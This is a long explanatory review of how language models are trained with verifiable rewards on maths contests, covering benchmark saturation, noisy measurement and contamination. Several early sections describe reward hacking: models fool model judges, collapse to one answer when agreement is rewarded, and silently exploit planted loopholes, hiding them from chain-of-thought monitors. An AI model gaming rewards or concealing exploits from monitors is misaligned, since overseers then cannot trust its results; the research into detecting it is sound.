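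Huang and colleagues think that such judges can be fooled partly because they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which lets irrelevant text in an answer steer them. When they used a judge that gives its verdict directly, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. That was a single run, but it suggests that hacking isn't inevitable with a model as judge. The general-purpose judge was also easy to fool in direct tests, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it went unexploited in training only because their 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to find its faults. Models that grade the reasoning instead of the answer can be exploitable too.

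### When agreement is the reward

Some training methods don't use reference answers. Instead, the model writes several solutions to a problem, the most common answer becomes the reference, and every solution that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. This can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the majority answer even when it was wrong, so they correctly earned no reward.

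Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,400 contest-style problems. Its accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with real reference answers, then began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, just as the reward jumped. The model had started giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. A model that is right half the time and makes scattered errors gets an average reward of about 0.5, while one that always gives the same answer gets 1.

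*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows two solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution and the other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model answered 0 to both and earned full reward because all its other attempts also gave 0. The right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, were in its written reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics training, where the model puts a wrong but consistent answer in the box while its reasoning stays largely intact. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found essentially random text before the repeated answer.

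According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the same algorithm can be safe with few training problems but collapse with many. Shared parameters can favour sound methods because those work across many problems, but when the reward is for agreement, a model can earn it on every problem by always giving the same answer.

Real reference answers remove this incentive, since answering 0 then earns the reward only when 0 is correct. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model with reference answers for comparison, its accuracy kept improving.

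### Loopholes planted on purpose

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted two loopholes in mathematics training to study hacking that leaves no obvious trace. In one version, the prompt contained the right answer, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Models learned to exploit both loopholes without mentioning them in the chain of thought. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation that produced it, a model took longer to exploit the loophole but still ended up with nearly full reward.

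One example asks for the number of ways to arrange two Chinese, two English and three maths books on a shelf. The Chinese books must be together, as must the English books, and no two maths books may touch. The two pairs can go in 2 orders, each pair can be arranged internally in 2 ways, and the maths books can fill the three gaps in 6 ways, so the answer is 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48. The model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, which matches the leaked answer, but that product is 96.

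Wang and colleagues detect hacks by measuring how early the model's answer is fixed. They cut the chain of thought at several points, made the model answer immediately, and averaged the reward over five answers at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of this average plotted against the share of the reasoning kept. It is close to 1 if the model has the answer from the outset and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of its reasoning. They flagged a solution if its score exceeded the model's average before training. To find out which solutions really were hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or regraded the solution with a correct checker.

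The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, so a perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the method scored close to 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning and looked for cheating levelled off at about 0.7. When only a quarter of the problems had leaked answers, or only half had the faulty checker, the method still rose above 0.8 and beat the monitor. The monitor did especially badly with the faulty checker, because the hacking model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end.

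These loopholes were simple, and the method requires a starting model that does not already exploit them. A model may also reach an answer early without exploiting a loophole, either because it knows the answer to an easy problem at once or because it keeps writing long after it has solved a harder one. A high score would therefore be hard to interpret on contest problems that a model nearly always gets right.

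### Contests with whole-number answers

An AIME checker has to compare two whole numbers below 1,000. Such numbers have few equivalent forms, and the off-by-one fault that Xin found never occurs below 10,000. Rule-based checkers fail mostly on more complicated answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined 168 answers on which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and found that o3 was right in 94% of cases.

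False rejections are more likely on MATH-500 because it includes fractions and algebraic expressions, but they lower scores rather than inflate them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%, so at most 2.7% of its answers can have been falsely rejected. Because the checker's rules almost never accept a wrong answer, its errors are a poor explanation for near-perfect scores.

Rejecting correct answers can affect what a model learns. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding a general-purpose judge during training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.3% to 20.4%, even though every AIME answer is a whole number. The training problems had more varied answers, and the judge accepted some correct ones that the rules had rejected.

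When a model is trained on contest problems with a competent rule-based checker, recalled answers, unsound steps and reasoning written for show are therefore more serious concerns than a fooled checker. A better checker would still have rewarded the solution to the bookshelf problem, because its final answer, 48, is correct.

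## What does a near-perfect score on AMC, AIME or MATH-500 show?

Competent answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer to a contest problem, so a near-perfect score means that nearly all of the final answers are right. It is harder to tell whether one near-perfect model is better than another, or whether a new training method caused a gain of a few points, because the tests are small and research groups measure scores differently.

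### How high the scores are

The *AIME* leaderboard from the evaluation company Vals AI averages each model's score over eight runs on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 14.0%, and its o1, announced the following month, scored 71.5%. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 93.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 98.1%. The median human contestant gets 4 to 6 of the 15 questions right, or 27% to 40%. By April 2026 the top 12 models all scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

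Models soon came close to perfect scores on newer contests too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 2026 AIME scores of 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. On the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), Qwen3.7 Max has the top score in LLM Stats' *HMMT Feb 26*, at 97.1%. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform they built to test models on new contests. They have now retired all of its contest tests because of saturation and concerns about contamination, and they test models on results from recent research papers instead.

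Models reached near-perfect scores on the easier tests earlier. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 99.4% on 40 AMC problems and 97.8% on MATH, but only 78.3% on the 2025 AIME. Polaris-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, also scored 99.5% on the AMC problems.

### Which models are near the ceiling

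Many RLVR experiments use small models that are nowhere near the ceiling on AIME. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) is a typical case. Its main experiment starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions, here called R1-Distill-1.5B:

| Test set | Before RLVR | After ordinary GRPO | After the paper's own method |
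|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 9.7% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| MATH-500 | 79.2% | 85.4% | 88.8% |

Some larger open models are also far from perfect scores. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* listed OLMo-3.1 (32 billion parameters) at 50.6% and Arcee-Trinity-Mini (26 billion) at 36.9%.

A small model can still score close to the maximum. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solutions from stronger models and then with RLVR, where the mathematics reward depended mainly on final answers. It scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, which is therefore close to saturated for this model, and 89.3% on HMMT 2025. It scored 76.4% on 400 short-answer problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so that set is not yet close to saturated for it.

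Scores labelled "AMC" need particular care because the label covers different sets of problems. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 52.8% on the "AMC" set in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 53.1% on the "AMC12" set that Kim and colleagues used, and 72.8% on Tu and colleagues' 40 problems. RLVR raised the model's score on the *Revisiting* set to 70.4%. Someone who compared that 70.4% with the 72.8% the model scored on the 40 problems before RLVR would wrongly conclude that the training had made it slightly worse.

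### What a small test can resolve

Suppose that the problems on a test are a random draw from all those the contest might have set. If a model's true accuracy on such problems is a, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, this gives:

| Test set | Problems | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 4.0 points | 21% |
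| AMC, smaller set | 40 | 3.4 points | 13% |
| AMC, larger set | 83 | 2.4 points | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | practically zero |

Researchers usually give two models the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise than these errors suggest. Even so, a standard sign test finds a significant difference at the 5% level only if one model solves at least six problems that the other fails, even if the other solves none that the first fails. (The probability of a six-to-none split by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%. For five to none, it is 6.3%.) Six problems are worth 20 percentage points on a 30-problem AIME set and 1.2 points on MATH-500. If a model gets 25 of 30 AIME problems right, this test cannot show from a single run that another model is better, because the other model can solve at most five problems that the first failed.

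Recent open models that differ in general ability often get similar AIME scores. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on 30 AIME problems next to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general ranking that combines many tests. Of the 19 models with the highest index, 17 solved between 26 and 29 problems. Kimi K3, first on the index, solved 28, and Qwen3.7-Plus, nineteenth, solved 29. GLM-5.3, second on the index, solved only 23.

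Averaging repeated runs removes only part of the uncertainty in a model's score. A model might always solve 28 of the 30 problems in a set, solve one in half of its runs, and never solve the last. Its true average on this set is 95%, and single runs give either 93.3% or 96.7%. Averaging many runs removes that variation but not the luck of which 30 problems were in the set, so the standard error falls only from 4.0 points to 3.6. Repeated runs can establish how well a model does on one set, but researchers need more problems to learn how well it does on contest problems in general.

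*Hermes* (2026) pools eight AIME and HMMT contests into a 238-problem test, which reduces the standard error to 1.4 points for a model scoring 95%. In the copies the researchers had collected, two 2026 AIME problems did not match the official wording, and the 148 HMMT problems needed 19 corrections to their wording or answers. One wrong reference answer on a 30-problem test lowers a flawless model's score by 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the best models.

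### How much of a reported gain survives a second measurement

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which words the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 points on 40 AMC problems. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy also varied by up to 8 points depending on which of five computing clusters it ran on.

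They then retested published models with the same software, averaging ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the larger tests. Tu and colleagues did something similar with 32 runs, the same answer checker and the same limits on the length of a solution. Both groups tested models that other researchers had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Their scores on the 2024 AIME were:

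| Model | Originally reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point | – | 31.2% | 28.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 48.1% | 45.6% | – |

Open-RS3's apparent gain disappears in both reproductions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a gain of 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 2.1 from the variation between runs. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, is too large to be explained by sampling variation. Nemotron's second version also improved, scoring 51.8% in Tu and colleagues' tests, 20 points above the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of the reinforcement learning they examined had added little to R1-Distill-1.5B. That is a fair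 reading of the models they tested in early 2025, but the Nemotron results show that it does not hold for RLVR as a whole.

The originally reported scores are the weakest evidence in the table. Tu and colleagues admit that some sources report a single attempt per problem while others average many, with different sampling settings, so the differences between reported and retested scores reflect both method and performance. They treat these differences as evidence that scores are sensitive to how they are measured. Some models also scored higher in their test than originally reported. Nemotron's first version, for example, scored 85.7% on the AMC problems, compared with a reported 79.3%.

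If a paper gives the trained model several attempts at each problem (pass@k) but the baseline only one (pass@1), it credits the training with any improvement that comes from the extra attempts. Tu and colleagues want papers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, using the same settings and at least three seeds.

A model can also improve on one year's exam but not on the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using reinforcement learning. It scored 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, 10 points more than the base model. On the 2025 AIME it scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for the base model. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training or the choices made during it suited the older test too closely. The 2025 exam was also harder for these models, which left less room for a gain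 to appear. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the same base model's score from 64.3% to at least 76.5% in all three versions they tested, so the training had a large effect on easier problems.

### Fewer questions left unanswered

A score can rise because a model answers questions that it used to decline. With an outcome reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so an attempt can only help. Tu and colleagues looked for this effect in short factual questions rather than mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same base, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6%, compared with 27.5% for V3), though its accuracy on the questions that only it attempted was modest. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than V3's did.

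Imitating long solutions was enough to make one model almost stop declining to answer, so the outcome reward is not the only possible cause. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained only to imitate R1's solutions left 76 and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the shared questions stayed at about 17% for all three.

Guessing can't explain much of a near-perfect AIME score, because a guess is very unlikely to be right unless the model has already narrowed the answer down. A model can also say when it is guessing, although a score that counts only right answers doesn't record this. On MathArena's August 2026 set of research questions, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra got 13 final answers wrong and presented all of them as guesses.

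### How widespread saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, systematically studied 60 text-based tests of language models, not only mathematical ones. They call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call the test stagnated, because better models may still differ measurably in their scores.

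Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, s₁ − s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²).

The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. For the five best models on Vals AI's AIME leaderboard, the gap is 98.13 − 96.67 = 1.46 points. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test of n problems had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. For 60 problems, this gives an error of 8.1 points and an index of 0.97, which falls in their highest category. The ordinary formula gives an error of 2.9 points and an index of 0.78, one category lower.

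By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on the √n rule. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of problems instead, the order of the tests changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking of the tests is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

Older tests and smaller tests tended to be more saturated. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The age trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors in a model that considered all the factors together. Neither keeping the questions private nor asking for free answers instead of multiple choice made a clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to say much about privacy.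 AIME sets are very small, so this pattern suggests they saturate quickly, but new ones appear every year.

Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. They argue that if a test is valid, scores that converge near the top can mean that models have mastered the task. Such scores can also mean that the test is too coarse to measure the remaining differences between models.

### Ranking models and judging their reasoning

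A saturated test can't rank the leading models because their scores are all close to the maximum. This would be true even if every solution were flawless, so it is a separate question from whether the solutions are sound.

The arithmetic does not support the second claim, that high scores hide poor reasoning. A high AIME score rules out blind guessing, but a model could get the same score by reasoning soundly, by reaching the answers through unsound steps or by remembering the problems.

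Results on harder tests don't show whether a model reasoned soundly on easier ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, GLM 5.2 and Inkling are 2.1 points apart on the 2026 AIME but score 20.9% and 5.4% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The AIME scores evidently don't reflect a large difference in ability, but Inkling could have reasoned soundly about every AIME problem and still lacked the physics for CritPt.

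Low scores can hide poor reasoning as easily as high ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that gets 24% on the 2026 AIME may have reached many of its right answers by unsound steps. In the earlier single-problem calculation, the share of right answers reached by unsound steps stayed the same however high accuracy rose. To measure that share, researchers need to test the model on problems it has not seen and check its solutions as well as its answers.

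## How much of the score comes from having seen the problems before?

Contest problems and their solutions appear on public websites, and developers train base models on huge amounts of web text, so test problems can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for signs of contamination in a model's output.

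### Finishing a half-shown problem

Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word, and how often it contained the right answer. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, for comparison:

| Test set | Llama: exact ending | Qwen: exact ending | Qwen: right answer from 60% | Qwen: right answer from full problem |
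|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The last two sets came out after Qwen2.5, and the model could not complete any of their problems. Its success on the older sets is hard to explain unless their text was in its training data.

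The test becomes less reliable when the model sees more of the problem. With 80% shown, Llama also completed the text of 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems and 10% of the 2025 AIME problems exactly, presumably because contest problems often end with a standard request, such as "find m + n."

The Llama base model is a weak comparison for the answer rates because it got only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems right. Its instruction-tuned version got 43.6% right when given the complete problems and 15.0% when given the first 60% of each, so a partial problem is sometimes enough for a right answer. The difference between Llama and Qwen is clearer on the AMC problems. Cutting the text to 60% lowered the instruction-tuned Llama model's score from 21.7% to 3.6%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's only from 53.0% to 43.4%. Qwen also scored 43.4% when given just 40% of each problem.

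This evidence allows only a rough bound on the share of a score that comes from memory, because a model can remember a problem and also be able to solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 and could complete 54.6%, so it solved at least 17.6% of the problems without being able to complete them. It may still have remembered some of those in different words.

Tu and colleagues repeated the test with the same model on MATH-500 and found a lower rate of 41.2%, so the figure depends on the set-up. They also checked whether Qwen models are just good at finishing questions in general. Given the first 80% of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of them exactly, compared with 19.9% for a Llama model. They caution that the test can miss leaked problems that a model remembers only loosely.

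Their results for the newer Qwen3 base models show that recall tends to increase with size. These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Qwen3 base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | 18.8% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 29.6% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 39.8% | 40.0% | 0% |
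| 30 billion | 45.6% | 40.0% | 0% |

Further training makes the signs that a model has seen the problems before much fainter. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed the text of 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while the finished Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. The finished model may no longer have the problems memorized, or it may only be less likely to continue a problem's text.

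### Rewards that ignore the answer

If a model already knows many of the answers, almost any training that gets it to write them down could raise its score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something close to this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with increasingly poor substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
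|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the true reward, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. It can't have worked by rewarding mostly right answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

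The effect of substitute rewards depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing from random rewards, or got worse. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which the model cannot have seen, substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards were clearly better.

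### Leaked answers, old habits or a bad prompt

Wu and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains mainly to contamination, which fits the weak results on the 2025 AIME. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a mechanism inside Qwen2.5 that could produce these gains. They traced the retrieval of memorised solutions to layers 18 to 20, with later layers adapting the result. This is evidence that recall occurs under such training, but it does not measure how much of the gain comes from recall.

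Shao and colleagues instead emphasise habits the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. In one example, the model had to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program, made up its output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Starting every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

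Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen such habits through clipping, the part of GRPO's formula that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, within which random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Outside that range, clipping removes pushes that would move the probability further away, so the average push is back toward the range.

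A token with a starting probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only cross the lower limit. There, the average update raises its probability. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Wu and colleagues, who give this example, use the same mechanism to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, so clipping and contamination can both be part of the explanation.

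In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to an update was at most about a seventeenth the size of the unclipped part. That calculation isn't conclusive, because the unclipped part averages out over many random rewards while clipping's smaller contribution keeps pushing in one direction. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since training without clipping often improved the model and training with clipping sometimes made it worse. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, although some individual runs improved by chance.

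Chen and colleagues think that a model's strength matters more. If n of G sampled solutions are right, they calculate that random rewards cost the right solutions an expected

n(G − n)/G

in total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation. With 14 of 16 right, this is 1.75, compared with 4 when 8 are right. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. And it always equals the whole advantage that a true reward would have given, so random rewards leave right answers with no advantage on average. The formula may help to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

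To show that the effect is not confined to contaminated Qwen models, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. However, they say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this result does not rule out leaked problems as the cause.

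A simpler explanation for much of the gain may be that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's question, and 72.2% without it. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with random rewards, its score rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, still slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Training with true rewards raised it from the same starting score to 78.5%. By this comparison, random rewards produced no gain, and true rewards added about 6 points rather than 29.

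The template also reduced recall. When shown only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. Adapting to the template could therefore restore access to memorised answers as well as better working habits. The template also lowered scores on new problems, so memory does not explain the whole effect. On the 2025 AIME, the model averaged 6.9% over 16 attempts without the template and 3.5% with it.

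Gupta and Joshi regard the debate as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are compatible, and the template result limits all of them for this model, because the model could already achieve most of the random-reward gain before training.

### Training on problems that nobody has seen

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. In separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step expressions, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps, which largely disappeared at 10. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

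The correct reward in this experiment was more informative than the usual 1 or 0. The answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never have matched one exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For a reference answer b and a model's answer a, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of their expressions equals 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8586 would earn 0.9998, and an answer of 8585 would earn about 0.5. The model thus learned from near misses, which it could not do with an ordinary outcome reward.

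Arithmetic is also an imperfect stand-in for contest mathematics. The expression specifies every operation, so the model only has to calculate accurately and doesn't have to choose a method. A habit that helps with contest problems, such as setting a problem up as a program, helps less here. Contamination would explain why random rewards fail on arithmetic, but they could also fail because they bring out useful habits that this task doesn't need. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a similar failure on newly generated whole-number arithmetic, and either explanation could account for that result too.

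Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can help on new problems. They worked with OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved throughout its training, and tested it on newly generated grade-school problems. They compared a copy from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add selected, task-focused data. Both copies trained on identical solutions with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of solutions:

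| Source of the solutions | Copy being trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The test problems were new, so leaks cannot explain these gains. The best runs are less impressive than they look, because each was chosen as the best of 16 by test accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. The average gains involve no such selection, and they are clearly larger for the later copy.

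In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a marked line, one of the 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from random tokens, so it probably learned to respond to the instruction by using what it already knew. This supports the explanations based on habits and format.

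It also makes random rewards a weaker test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not improve the model, and takes this as a sign that its developers had removed test problems from the training data. But Mao and colleagues got gains without leaked problems, and Chen and colleagues found little gain in a smaller Qwen-Math model that they considered potentially contaminated, so the test can't prove whether a model's training data included test problems.

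### Leaks that later training hides

Developers can also introduce test problems after pretraining, by accident or on purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, did this deliberately. They trained two models to imitate a stronger model's solutions, with or without solutions to half the questions in six tests, and then applied GRPO. The average scores were:

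| Solutions imitated | Questions used for GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Clean and leaked | None | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | Clean and leaked | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Clean and leaked | Clean | 45.6% | 41.7% |

In these experiments, leaked problems inflated scores mainly through imitation rather than through the outcome reward. Imitating leaked solutions raised scores by 7 to 9 points. Using leaked questions only for GRPO, where the model had to find the answers itself, lowered Qwen's score by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2. The GRPO runs were short, and longer training might have a larger effect.

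GRPO preserved most of the inflation but made the leak harder to detect. After GRPO on clean questions, the models that had seen leaked solutions still had an advantage of 5.0 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama. Wang and colleagues then tried ten detection methods and measured how often each gave a leaked question a higher score than a clean one, where guessing would achieve 50%. One simple method checks for unusually high probabilities in the model's own solutions. Its success rate for Qwen fell from 75.5% before GRPO to 61.3% after it, and longer training brought it close to 50%.

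Clipping was largely responsible. When Wang and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the same method still succeeded 73.3% of the time. They argue that clipping makes the model's probabilities on leaked and clean questions more alike, but that the leaked solutions still affect its answers.

The detectors did even worse when models saw the leaked solutions at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained them further on solutions to test questions. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 33.3% to 51.7%. Almost every detector then performed close to chance, including a test of verbatim recall. Part of a model's score may therefore come from leaked solutions even if the model cannot complete half-shown problems.

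### Changed numbers and new exams

Changing a known problem is another way to separate recall from reasoning. A model that has memorised only the answer should fail when the numbers change. Shao and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when they change the numbers in problems from common tests, and that this agrees with *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a benchmark of altered MATH problems. The model had therefore learned more than a list of answers. But when they rewrote the problems with a different story, it stopped writing code, so its choice of method depended partly on familiar wording. They suspect that it had seen many similar solutions with code during pretraining. Changing the numbers would not reveal this familiarity, because the same method still works.

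Testing a model on an exam newer than the model avoids the problem of leaked questions. DeepSeek released its R1-Distill models in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME. Tu and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 69.1% on the 2024 AIME and 55.5% on the 2025 one. Given the first 60% of each problem, its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, could complete 40% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones. If the two exams were equally hard, leakage could account for the difference of about 14 points, but not for the 55.5% scored on the 2025 exam.

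Even the 14 points are probably not all due to leakage. Wang and colleagues' starting scores for two smaller R1-Distill models give a rough comparison between the 2024 and 2025 exams. The model built on Qwen fell from 53.7% to 39.3%, a drop of 14.4 points. The one built on Llama3.1-8B, which could not complete any of the 2024 problems, fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, a drop of 10.0 points. With so few problems, the difference between the drops could be due to chance. Both models were also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and DeepSeek-R1 may have been trained on the 2024 exam. Still, the drop for the Llama version suggests that the 2025 exam was harder.

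Contamination is a serious problem for experiments that start from Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 base models and measure progress on MATH-500, AMC or the 2024 AIME. Gains on these benchmarks can come from recall of problems the model has already seen, and even training with a random reward can appear to help. There is less evidence about the newest models. A model released after the 2026 AIME could have trained on its problems, so a near-perfect score on that exam could come from recall.

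Recall can contribute to the score only if the model has already memorized relevant material from its training data. An outcome reward can then make that memory easier to use.

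## How often is a right answer reached by unsound reasoning?

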